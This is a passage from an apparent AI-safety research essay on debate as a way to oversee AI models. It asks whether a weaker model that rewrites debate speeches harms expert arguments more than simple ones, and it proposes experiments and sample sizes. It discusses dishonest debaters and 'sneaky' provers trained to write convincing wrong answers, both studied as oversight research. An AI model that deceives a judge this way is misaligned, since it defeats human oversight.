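The same inequality applies to a rewriter that turns true steps into false ones, even if its errors aren't independent. If each step has a 5% chance of being spoiled, a conclusion that needs all twelve steps can fail up to 60% of the time, which happens when the rewriter never spoils two steps in the same speech. The conclusion about most studies fails at most 20% of the time, however many studies there are, and far less often if the errors are independent. The number of steps in an argument therefore matters less than how much the argument depends on each one.

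Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows whether each of its claims is true. They also prove that an honest estimator without much more computing power than a dishonest prover can win against it on average, even if the prover's argument is unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

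Prover-estimator debate rejects the arguments for a correct answer if all of them are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they consider it safer to reject both. The protocol itself therefore disadvantages correct arguments that depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may be among these, and that a program could check those proofs instead.

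A rewriter would probably make this tendency stronger. The estimator contributes mostly numbers, which even a weak model can copy, while the prover has to explain its claims in words. If the rewriter turns one of the prover's true claims into a false one, the estimator's doubts about it will look justified. A dishonest prover would be at a disadvantage too, so both correct and incorrect arguments would be rejected more often.

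It isn't clear yet how well the protocol works in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters as both prover and estimator, using questions about long stories. Neither role improved much. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate after training, the three-billion-parameter prover split claims into smaller ones that had little to do with the originals.

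Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, rather than to the small size of their models. The experiment doesn't establish that, since they tried no large models, kept the debates shallow and had noisy feedback on the final claims. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. But the prover had trouble keeping smaller claims connected to larger ones, so a model of this size may not preserve the structure of an expert argument.

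### When does each case hold?

Rewriting is most likely to damage a correct argument more than a wrong one when the correct argument depends on a long chain of reasoning with no alternative route and the wrong one is short and familiar. In a debate about a surprising new theorem, for example, one side might have to present a proof in which every line matters, while the other only has to point out that the result contradicts what most textbooks suggest. If the debaters can't correct the rewrites, the correct side could easily lose.

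Rewriting should be much safer in a debate about whether a drug works, if there are many good trials and most of them found that it does. The rewriter could misreport several trials without changing the overall picture. Here the wrong side might need the more delicate argument, such as that a particular bias affected only the successful trials.

The correct side also sometimes has the simpler argument, even in a technical subject. *Writeup* describes a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. The honest debater could argue that, ignoring friction, it must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest debater could use a longer argument based on the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, and the honest debater couldn't find the flaw in it. A clumsy rewriter would probably damage the Bernoulli argument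 more, which would help the judge.

The person running a debate doesn't know in advance which side is right, so they can't tell which of these situations they are in just by comparing the lengths of the speeches. But if one side's case depends on every step and the other's doesn't, rewriting will probably weaken the first case more, whether or not it is true.

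## Has the uneven loss been observed, and how could it be measured?

No published experiment appears to have measured uneven loss. To test for it directly, researchers could have models of different strengths rewrite debates whose correct answers are known, then record which side judges choose after reading each version. Several studies have done part of this.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models of several sizes to improve student essays and other argumentative texts. On the longer texts, the models cut the length by between 5% and 37% on average, and they often merged sentences. The structure of the arguments also became shallower, as measured by a program that arranges the parts of a text in a tree according to how they relate to each other. Huber and Niklaus see a shallower tree as a sign that a text is easier to understand, but flattening the argument would also make the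 tree shallower. The revised texts scored higher for persuasiveness when models rated them, but Huber and Niklaus did not check whether a judge reading them would reach the right answer.

The two Bloomz models in the study wrote such short, barely legible texts that Huber and Niklaus left both models out of the analysis. A test of weak rewriters would have to count such failures, because a judge in a real debate must decide even if one speech makes no sense.

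*Same Facts, Different Remedy* recorded GPT-4o-mini's decisions about what remedy consumers should get for their complaints. Its decisions were slightly more generous when a complaint sounded educated or well-off. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style reduced those two gaps by 94% and 87%. The study also made some complaints stronger or weaker by changing their facts, and after rewriting, the decisions responded to these changes 99% as much as before. So the rewriter removed most of the effect of style and kept the facts that mattered. But a complaint rarely depends on a dozen connected steps, and there was no capability gap, since GPT-4o-mini had also written the versions that it rewrote.

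*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* provides the clearest case of a change in form helping one side. It compares debates where the debaters could use only quotations from a story, only their own arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, which strongly helped the correct side, and less accurate with arguments alone. But the debaters wrote different speeches for each format, so the results don't show what happens when someone rewrites the same speech.

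### Do harder texts suffer more from rewriting?

A few studies have compared how well models restate or edit easier and harder material, with mixed results. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* reports that when ChatGPT paraphrased sentences, it made more unwanted changes on tasks that people rated as hard, and was even more likely to make the wrong type of change. This supports the idea that difficulty causes damage, but people rated the difficulty of the type of change, not of the sentence's subject.

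*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) offers slight evidence to the contrary. It tested two models with seven billion parameters each on original and paraphrased science questions from an easy set and a harder one. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by six or seven percentage points on the harder set and by up to ten on the easy set. This evidence is limited because a question that is hard to answer can still be easy to restate.

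Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* that technical material survived better than everyday writing. They had models edit documents from 52 fields and then undo the edit, and scored how closely the result matched the original. After one such round trip, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering documents and 89.9% on everyday ones. Repetitive documents with many numbers held up best, while natural prose, which makes up most of an expert argument in a debate, did worse.

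The editor's strength mattered much more. Averaged over all fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% after one round trip and GPT-5 Nano only 30%. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly changed it into something incorrect. The comparison of document types comes closest to measuring uneven loss, but it covers only GPT-5.2, so it doesn't show whether a weaker editor would have done disproportionately badly on technical documents.

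These results make it risky to assume that a rewriter will damage an argument more just because its subject is advanced. The number of interdependent steps and how much of the reasoning is in prose may predict the damage better.

### What does a changed verdict mean?

Suppose a judge picks Alice after reading the original speeches and Bob after reading the rewrites. The rewriter may have lost a step in Alice's argument or removed a style that was helping her, or the judge may be sensitive to small differences in wording.

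In *Judging the Judges*, the four models that preferred formatted text chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time. A rewriter that removes formatting but leaves the arguments unchanged could therefore change many model verdicts and have much less effect on human verdicts.

Wording that seems irrelevant can also change a verdict. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, GPT-4o-mini read differently worded versions of complaints and made decisions about paying compensation. Its decisions differed for 3.8% of the pairs of versions of the same complaint. Two other models checked a sample of the complaints for versions with important changes to the facts. With those versions excluded, the remaining pairs still disagreed 94% as often as before. Some verdicts will therefore change after any rewrite, even an accurate one.

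An unchanged win rate is also ambiguous. If removing style raises the correct side's win rate by five points and losing steps of the argument lowers it by five, the rewrite will appear to have had no effect.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in reward models, which score other models' answers to guide their training. To test whether a reward model scores answers higher for being cheerful, a researcher could have a language model make gloomy answers cheerful and compare the scores. But the language model may change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct spelling mistakes unasked, so a higher score might be due to the spelling.

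RATE's solution is to rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewritten versions with each other. Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be the rewriter's versions of y with and without the attribute, such as cheerfulness. The estimate for each text is:

> text with the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
>
> text without the attribute: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

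RATE then averages these differences. Both versions in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it correctly estimated an effect of zero. Across many reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many mistakes were added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as the mistakes increased.

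In a debate, the attribute could be the debater's own style. The rewriter would put Alice's speech in a neutral style and then try to restore her original style. If it dropped "in each size group" in the first rewrite, both rewritten versions would lack those words, so any difference in their verdicts would be due to style. Comparing the verdicts on the restored version and the original would show the effect of losing the words, because the two would share a style but only the original would contain the condition.

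RATE assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. It also assumes that these changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE works when both assumptions hold, but they don't claim that real rewriters always meet them.

Lost steps are likely to violate the first assumption. Once GPT-4o has corrected the spelling in the first rewrite, the second has no spelling left to correct. But if the first rewrite drops a step of the argument, the second can drop another, and it can't restore the missing one.

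If each step survives a rewrite 95% of the time, as assumed earlier for illustration, a twelve-step argument survives one rewrite 54% of the time and two rewrites 29% of the time. If a broken argument loses its side 40 points, the once-rewritten and twice-rewritten versions will differ by about ten points even if style has no effect. For a two-step argument, the same error is under four points. RATE would therefore be least accurate for the expert arguments that matter most here, and would count the extra damage as an effect of style.

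The second assumption may fail too, since a missing condition could do more harm in a confident speech than in a cautious one.

Other work also suggests that the effect of rewriting in one direction can be a poor predictor of the effect in the other. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to suggest which behaviours a reward model favours, then tested each suggestion by adding the behaviour to one answer and removing it from another. In one of their most successful setups, adding the behaviour raised the score 65% of the time, but only 48% of the suggestions worked in both directions. The rewrites may have had different side effects, or the reward model may have responded differently to each change.

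### A direct test

A direct test of uneven loss needs two kinds of debate. In the first, the correct answer depends on an expert argument and the wrong answer has a simple one, as with Alice and Bob. In the second, the correct answer has the simple argument and the wrong answer depends on the expert one.

Debates of the two kinds can be very similar. Suppose doctors assign a drug by tossing a coin, and patients who take it recover more often. One debater reports these overall rates. The other divides the patients by their blood pressure after treatment and finds that those who took the drug recovered less often in each group. This sounds like Alice's argument, but here the simple argument is right, because the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, and comparing patients who end up with the same blood pressure hides some of its benefit. Pairing similar debates like these would keep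 differences in topic or vocabulary from distorting the results.

In a test of this loss, strong models would write the debates, and specialists would decide which speeches count as expert before anyone rewrites them. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) defines a difficult text as one whose translation is likely to be poor, and compares texts translated by the same system. The test should likewise compare speeches rewritten by the same model. But if researchers used that model's errors to decide which arguments were expert, they would guarantee that expert arguments lost more.

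Each judge would then read either the original or the rewritten debate and choose an answer. The simplest version would have one speech from each side, since rebuttals rarely changed verdicts in the study by Elasky and colleagues. This version would show how much damage a rewriter does when the debaters cannot repair it.

The measure of uneven loss is the difference between two changes:

> uneven loss = (change in the correct side's win rate when its argument is expert) − (change when its argument is simple)

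A negative result means that correct arguments lose more when they are expert. The earlier model of damage to both speeches, with 95% of steps surviving, gives an example:

| Kind of debate | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert correct, simple wrong | 80% | 63% | −17 points |
| Simple correct, expert wrong | 80% | 83% | +3 points |

The measure is −17 − 3 = −20 points. If rewriting instead lowered the correct side's win rate by ten points in both kinds of debate, the measure would be zero despite the serious harm. Researchers should therefore report both changes as well as the difference.

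Before rewriting, the correct side should also win about equally often in both kinds of debate. If it wins 95% of one kind and 60% of the other, its win rate has much more room to fall in the first, so equal damage could look uneven.

The test should vary the rewriter and the judge separately. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) had models paraphrase mathematical statements and translate them into a formal language. The results depended on which model did each job. Similarly, rewriting complaints in one style reduced GPT-4o-mini's biases but reversed two biases of another system. The judges should include people, because Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on models.

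### How many judgments would it take?

The test has four cells, one each for the original and rewritten versions of each kind of debate. If the correct side wins about 70% of the time and the judgments are independent, the variance of the win rate in a cell with n judgments is 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n, or 0.21 ÷ n. The measure combines four win rates, so its variance is four times as large, or 0.84 ÷ n.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a two-sided test, the difference must then be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 + 0.84). If d is the difference to detect, this gives:

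> n = 2.8² × 0.84 ÷ d²

| Difference to detect | Judgments per cell | Judgments in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 165 | 660 |
| 10 points | 660 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 2,600 | 10,500 |
| 4 points | 4,100 | 16,500 |

Arnesen and colleagues found that training their debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, so a rewriter that lowered accuracy by four points could cancel such a gain. In the illustrative model, uneven loss is about 20 points if the rewriter preserves 95% of steps, but only five if it preserves 99%. A small pilot study might therefore detect the effect of a careless rewriter but miss that of a fairly careful one.

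Several judgments of the same debate are not independent, because they share the same arguments. If ten people judged each debate and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need 2.8 times as many judgments as they would if the verdicts were independent, or about 1,850 per cell to detect a ten-point difference. More debates with fewer judgments of each would be better.

Model judges would be cheaper than human judges because the same model can read both versions of a debate without remembering the first. People would remember it, so different people would have to read each version. If the model's verdict changes between versions in 15% of debates, about 235 debates of each kind would be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

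Asking judges for probabilities as well as verdicts could also make the test more sensitive. When *Same Facts, Different Remedy* added facts that strengthened a complaint, one system's graded score reflected the change in 98% of cases, but its preferred remedy did so in only 69%.

### Separating damage from style

A clear difference between the two kinds of debate wouldn't prove that the rewriter had damaged any arguments. Technical language may impress judges, and a perfectly accurate rewrite would remove that advantage from expert arguments on both sides. The measure would then be negative even though no step was missing from any argument.

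To rule this out, a strong model should rewrite the same debates with the same instructions. Researchers don't have to trust this model in an experiment where they already know the answers. If expert arguments lose as much with the strong rewriter, the neutral style is probably responsible. If they lose more with the weak one, damage from the weak rewriter is a better explanation. The original versions cancel out of this comparison, leaving four cells of rewritten debates, so the sample sizes in the table still apply.

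An accurate paraphrase may change very little. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step where a record of reasoning went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrased the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, neither a detectable change. As a control, DeepSeek also paraphrased the step before the error, again with no detectable change. A debate experiment could include a similar control by rewriting only a passage the argument doesn't depend on.

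The weak and strong rewriters may also differ in how much style they remove. When GPT-4o-mini standardised complaints, it removed nearly all the differences in grammar between writers but left many of the differences in vocabulary. Researchers could check how much style each rewriter leaves by asking readers to guess which rewritten speeches were originally technical.

Weak models often delete text, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that longer arguments are more persuasive to model judges, so a shortened speech might lose even if it kept every step of the argument. To control for this, one version of the test should require rewrites to stay within, say, 10% of the original length. The researchers should have the rewriter try again when it misses this target, and they should still count the speeches for which it never succeeds. Those may be the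 hardest to rewrite, so excluding them could hide uneven loss.

Specialists should list the steps in each original argument and mark whether each one is intact, missing or changed in the rewrite. They shouldn't know which model wrote it. These marks would show how often steps survive, whether errors cluster, and whether the debates with lost steps are the ones in which verdicts change.

Automatic checks are not yet a good substitute. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) found that text-similarity measures detected deletions but missed insertions and substitutions. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched the originals, and compared its ratings with scores from programs written for each type of document. The correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 when the two documents had similar lengths. The ratings would therefore be least useful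 for rewrites about as long as the original.

Good results on planted errors can also be misleading. The two models that checked the complaints in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* caught 98% and 99% of the deliberate changes to facts. But on the ordinary rewrites, one reported important changes in 3.3% and the other in 11.7%, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Human specialists may disagree too, as the annotators of simplified scientific texts did, so at least two should mark each speech.

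The researchers should also remove one necessary step from some expert arguments by hand, without changing the style. This would measure how much losing a step lowers the win rate, which is assumed to be 40 points in the illustrative model. If the win rate hardly changes, the judges probably weren't following the argument in the first place, and a finding of no uneven loss would be weak evidence about the rewriter.

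## When does a lossy rewrite still help the judge?

A rewriter that loses part of Alice's argument could still improve the verdict if it also removes something that misleads the judge. A perfect judge would never benefit from such a rewrite, but the proof depends on several assumptions, most of which don't hold in real debates.

### An ideal judge never gains

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every decision that someone might base on it. We can treat a debate as such a source, because what the judge reads depends partly on chance and partly on which answer is true. Let μ be a table of how likely each possible text is if Alice is right, and how likely it is if Bob is right. Let Q be a table of how likely the rewriter is to turn each original into each possible rewrite. The probabilities of the texts that the judge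 reads are then:

> ν = μQ

Multiplying the tables gives the probability of each rewrite, summed over all the originals it could have come from. Q has the same entries whichever debater is right, so the rewriter adds no information about the answer. Statisticians call ν a garbling of μ.

According to Blackwell's theorem, ν is a garbling of μ if and only if an ideal judge can do at least as well with μ as with ν in every decision, whatever the judge believed beforehand and however bad each kind of mistake is. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for questions with two possible answers, which covers the case of Alice and Bob. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a more general proof.

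The half of the theorem that matters here has a short proof. A judge who has the originals can carry out the rewriter's procedure itself, using dice for any random choices, and then decide as it would have after reading the rewrite. So the judge can achieve anything with the originals that it can achieve with the rewrite.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, works through a small numerical case. With new labels, it could describe a debate:

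| | Originals seem to favour Alice | Originals seem evenly matched | Originals seem to favour Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is right | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Bob is right | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Suppose the rewriter makes each evenly matched debate seem to favour one side, with an equal chance of either, and leaves the rest unchanged. The rewrites then favour the correct side 75% of the time. A judge with no initial opinion would also have been right 75% of the time with the originals, by guessing whenever the sides seemed even, so counting correct verdicts would not reveal the loss.

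But the judge should be less confident when reading a rewrite. Alice is 86% likely to be right when the original favours her, but only 75% likely when the rewrite does. A judge who must be 80% sure before approving something could act on some of the originals but none of the rewrites. If the rewriter also reversed a fifth of the clear debates, the judge's accuracy would fall to 65%.

### Judges who misread the evidence

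An ideal judge gives every text exactly the weight it deserves, and so ignores jargon that is equally common on both sides. People don't ignore it, so they can judge better from a rewrite that contains less information.

We can restate an example from Whitmeyer (2023), *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, as a debate about a plan. Approving the plan gains 20 points if it is good and loses 30 if it is bad, so the judge should approve only if the plan is at least 60% likely to be good. The judge's initial estimate is 50%. A debate that seems to favour the plan should raise that estimate to about 56%, but the judge overreacts, raises it to 62.5% and approves the plan. On average, each approval loses almost two points. Without any debate, the judge would have rejected the plan and lost nothing.

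Too much caution can have a similar result. Suppose the plan's chance of being good, given the debate, is equally likely to be 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%, and the judge's estimate moves only half as far from 50% as it should. The judge then approves the plan only in the strongest case. If a rewriter hides the real difference between the moderate and strong cases, the correct estimate for both is 75%. The judge estimates 62.5% and approves both, which raises its average gain from 4.6 points to 5.

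Whitmeyer proves that such cases exist for almost any judge whose beliefs depart from the correct ones in a fixed way. With two possible answers, the only exceptions are certain judges who avoid extreme beliefs. A lossy rewrite can therefore help, but this result doesn't make that likely. A rewriter that drops "in each size group" from Alice's speech makes a strong case look weak, rather than blending moderate cases with strong ones.

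The theorem also assumes that the rewriter has no information about the truth beyond what the speeches contain. A model with some knowledge of chemistry might correct a debater's false claim, which would add information. It might also wrongly change a true claim that seems unlikely. And the short proof assumes that the judge could do the rewriting without help, which a lay reader of a technical debate cannot.

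### Would debaters write differently?

Blackwell's theorem assumes the speeches are fixed, but debaters who know about the rewriter may change what they write. Economists have studied a related problem, in which an adviser knows something a decision maker doesn't and their interests differ. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that making the channel between them unreliable can help both.

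The idea that noise can help communication is credited to Roger Myerson, whose example uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. An adviser sends the pigeon to a decision maker in just one of two situations. If it arrives, the decision maker knows which situation it is. If it doesn't, the pigeon may have got lost or never been sent. This uncertainty lets the two communicate when reliable messages would have been useless.

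In the main model of Blume and colleagues, the adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, and the decision maker tries to choose an action equal to it. The adviser wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount, called the bias. If the bias is 0.1 and messages always arrive intact, the adviser can credibly reveal only whether the number is above or below 0.3. Any finer message would tempt the adviser to exaggerate.

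Now suppose one message in 126 is replaced with a random one. The adviser can then reveal whether the number is below 0.04, between 0.04 and 0.32, or higher. The lowest group uses nearly all the available messages, so a random message will almost always look as if it came from that group. A decision maker who receives one of that group's messages allows for the chance of an error and chooses 0.10 instead of 0.02. That is closer to what the adviser wants, so the adviser is more willing to admit that the number is low.

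The decision maker's average squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The more informative messages alone would have reduced it by 0.0028. Most of that gain disappears because some messages are wrong (0.0004) and because the decision maker can't tell which ones (0.0015).

This gain is small and probably doesn't carry over to debate, because it depends on the adviser and the decision maker wanting roughly the same thing. Blume and colleagues note that at a bias of 0.5 or more, no communication is possible with or without noise. A debater assigned to Bob's answer is closer to that case, since it wants the answer to win whatever the truth is. The judge learns from debaters because it can check their arguments and hear their opponents, and the model includes neither. In the main model, errors are also equally common in all messages, while a rewriter is likely to make more of them in difficult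 passages.

Blume and colleagues make a more useful distinction between the harm from errors themselves and the harm from not knowing which messages are wrong. In their example, the second harm was over three times as large. Similarly, a judge who knows that some rewrites are faulty, but not which ones, has to trust the accurate ones less.

Rewriting could improve or worsen what debaters write. If jargon never reaches the judge, a debater trained to win has no reason to use it and can include more evidence instead. But the debater also has no reason to make an argument that the rewriter usually spoils, so an honest debater might learn to abandon its best argument for a weaker one that survives rewriting. An experiment that rewrites existing debates would miss both changes.

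### How much could a rewriter remove?

Liu and colleagues have the best available estimate of how far style moves human judges. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In four debates, one for each story, both sides argued plainly. In the other 64, one side used a manipulative style in its argument and rebuttal, while its opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain debate. Each side used the style in half of these 64 debates. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without the story, and chose a suspect.

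On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. No single style had a statistically significant effect:

| Style | Shift in points | Uncertainty range | Could a faithful rewriter remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the case around facts stated early on | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | Partly |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | No |
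| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | Yes |
| Padding | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | Partly |

The last column is a judgment about the debate setting, because the study involved no rewriting. A fallacy is part of the argument, so a faithful rewriter would keep it. The padded speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, and the first style changed where facts appeared in the argument. Only jargon was mainly a matter of wording, and its effect could be zero.

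The 8.6 points may also be too high for ordinary debates because Liu and colleagues kept only styled debates that had already swayed a judge. They showed each one to six model judges and generated a new version unless at least one judge moved towards the styled side and none moved away. On the other hand, debaters trained over many rounds might discover more effective styles than those in this study.

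The raw figures raise another doubt. In the plain debates, 71% of participants sided with the first speaker. The share was 67% when the first speaker used a manipulative style and 50% when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are half the difference between 67% and 50%. Compared with the plain debates, the first speaker gained nothing from style, while the second speaker gained a lot. Only 72 people read the plain debates, so this may be chance. The comparison with plain debates is therefore imprecise, but it is the one we most need, because a rewriter would turn styled debates into something like plain ones.

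Style also didn't make the judges less accurate overall, because it helped the correct side as often as the wrong one. By our calculation from the published figures, judges were right about 51% of the time in both plain and styled debates. Participants who could tell which side was using a manipulative style chose that side less often than other participants (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit (52% against 51%). So a rewriter could make verdicts less dependent on style without making them more accurate.

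Neutral wording would also leave any bias from speaking order in place, because one side still has to speak first. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so part of this difference may come from some stories being easier than others.

### The break-even rule

Rewriting pays when the style effect it removes is larger than the content loss it causes. For a debate in which the wrong side has the advantage in style:

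> change in the correct side's win rate = style advantage removed − content loss

In the illustrative model from earlier, where each step survives rewriting 95% of the time, the correct side loses about 4 points if its argument has two steps and about 18 if it has twelve. If rewriting also removed the whole 8.6 points, the correct side would have a net gain of about 5 points with the short argument and a net loss of about 10 with the long one.

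The result for the long argument doesn't depend much on the exact style effect, since even 14.2 points would not make up for losing 18. The result for the short one does, because 2.9 points would not cover a loss of 4. We can also turn the question round and ask how reliable the rewriter must be to break even:

| Style advantage removed | Survival needed per step, two steps | Survival needed per step, twelve steps |
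|---|---|---|
| 2.9 points | 96% | 99.4% |
| 8.6 points | 89% | 98% |
| 14.2 points | 80% | 96% |

These thresholds depend on the earlier assumption that the correct side loses 40 points when the rewrite drops a step. If judges are more forgiving of gaps, a less reliable rewriter would be good enough.

They also assume that the wrong side always has the advantage in style. Suppose it has the advantage in three quarters of debates and the correct side has it in the rest. Removing style then helps the correct side by 8.6 points in most debates and hurts it by 8.6 in the others, for an average gain of 4.3 points. That barely offsets the content loss in a two-step argument. If each side has the advantage equally often, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, removing style has no average gain to offset the content loss.

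Debaters with wrong answers have more reason to rely on style, because they have less good evidence to present. But when developers train one model to argue either side, it will probably learn the same stylistic tricks for both. If both sides use them equally well, the effects may roughly cancel even without a rewrite.

Comparing 8.6 points with these losses is also rough because the starting points differ. Judges in the detective study were right about half the time, while in the model the correct side starts out winning 80% of debates, and verdicts are harder to move at that level. On the statistical scale that Liu and colleagues used, an equally strong shift from 80% would be worth about 6.5 points, which is still more than the loss to a two-step argument.

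One of the detective stories, *The Diamond Necklace*, suggests how much a single detail can matter. The marks of pointed heels in a carpet are a clue to the thief's identity. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Those who noticed the marks may have been better readers, so the clue may not account for the whole difference. But cutting the description of the carpet as irrelevant could easily do more harm than leaving in a page of jargon.

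### Would the judge have missed the argument anyway?

The content loss also depends on what the judge would have understood from the originals. If the judge is stronger than the rewriter, Blackwell's proof applies almost directly. The judge could restate the speeches at least as well as the rewriter does, so it could have worked out anything it learns from the rewrite by reading the originals, and any benefit has to come from removing style.

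A strong judge may need that too. Liu and colleagues found no sign that experience protected people from the influence of style. Those who said they were familiar with a particular style followed it as often as everyone else did. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't. Experience was self-rated, and knowing many detective stories is different from being able to follow a technical argument. Still, the results give no reason to assume that abler judges are immune to style.

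There is a serious objection to counting the content loss when the judge is no stronger than the rewriter. If the rewriter can't follow Alice's twelve steps, the judge can't either, and would have gained nothing from reading them. The 18-point loss applies only if the judge benefits from having the argument intact. Otherwise the loss is close to zero, and even a small style effect would make rewriting worthwhile.

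This is right about judges below the ability floor that Elasky and colleagues describe, but it means that rewriting does the least harm where debate is least useful.

Other judges could understand an original argument that a rewriter of equal ability fails to restate. A judge only has to recognise the point, and a model can do that without stating it plainly, as in Zyskind's test. The objection holds only if understanding an argument is as hard as restating it.

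A rewriter and a judge of equal ability may also fail on different arguments. Suppose each understands 70% of expert arguments. If they fail on the same ones, the rewriter loses no argument that the judge would have understood. But if their failures are independent, only 49% of arguments will be understood by both. Using one model for both jobs should make the failures overlap more, though not completely, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next.

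The judge doesn't have to follow all twelve steps either. Bob may challenge only one, and a judge with the original speeches can go back and read that step closely. A rewriter that restates each speech as it arrives may cut that step before Bob challenges it.

Contrary to the objection, a spoiled argument can also be worse than one the judge can't follow. A judge who can't follow Alice's speech may recognise this and stay undecided, picking her half the time. But if the rewriter makes her seem to contradict herself, the judge has a clear reason to reject her. If the judge then picks her only 40% of the time, rewriting has lowered her win rate by ten percentage points, even though the judge got nothing from her original speech.

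The loss is smaller when the judge is no stronger than the rewriter, but it doesn't disappear. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how much the judge's failures overlap with the rewriter's, which nobody has measured for rewriting.

The prospects are best when the rewriter is stronger than the judge but weaker than the debaters. The judge can't do the rewriter's work itself, so Blackwell's proof no longer applies, and rewriting may increase what the judge understands. This happens when:

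> chance the argument survives × chance the judge follows the plain version > chance the judge follows the original

Suppose a twelve-step argument survives rewriting 54% of the time, as in the earlier model, and a lay judge can follow a plain version 80% of the time. The judge then follows the argument in about 43% of debates. Rewriting is an improvement, even before counting style, if the judge would have followed the original only 30% of the time, but it makes things worse if that figure is 60%. All of these figures are invented except the 43%, which follows from the first two. Carro and colleagues' results suggest only that lay people can follow some of what strong models write, at least in short speeches.

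To make an argument easier to follow, the rewriter has to explain terms like "confounds" as well as keep a neutral tone. If it understands Bob's simple case better than Alice's difficult one, it may explain his more clearly and give him an advantage he didn't have in the original debate.

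## What reduces the damage?

One way to reduce the damage is to train the debaters to write speeches that are easier to rewrite accurately. Developers could reward each debater according to the verdict a judge reaches after reading the rewritten debate. If the rewriter keeps dropping "in each size group" from Alice's speech, she loses debates she could have won. Over many rounds of training, she may learn to repeat the condition or give it a sentence of its own. The developers don't have to tell her which details the rewriter gets wrong, because those mistakes already affect her reward.

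The closest evidence comes from prover-verifier games, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a much weaker model can check.

### Writing for a weaker reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In the main experiment, the prover had used about a thousand times as much computing power in its initial training. The game alternates between two phases:

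1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It practises on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier scores highly. A prompt gives it either a helpful role, in which its answer should be right, or a sneaky role, in which its answer should be wrong.

The verifier then trains on the new solutions as well, so a trick that fooled it in one round is less likely to work in the next.

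For each problem, the prover writes several solutions, and its reward depends on how each one scores relative to their average:

> score above average, answer fits the role: reward = score − average
>
> score above average, answer doesn't fit the role: reward = −(score − average)
>
> any other score: reward = −1

Suppose a helpful prover's three solutions score 5, 5 and 2, for an average of 4. If the first is correct, it earns 1. If the second is wrong, it earns −1. The third earns −1 even if it is correct, because its score is below the average. So in this example, a correct solution that the verifier can't follow earns the same as a convincing wrong one.

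Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon looked so different that the verifier could tell them apart by style, without checking the mathematics.

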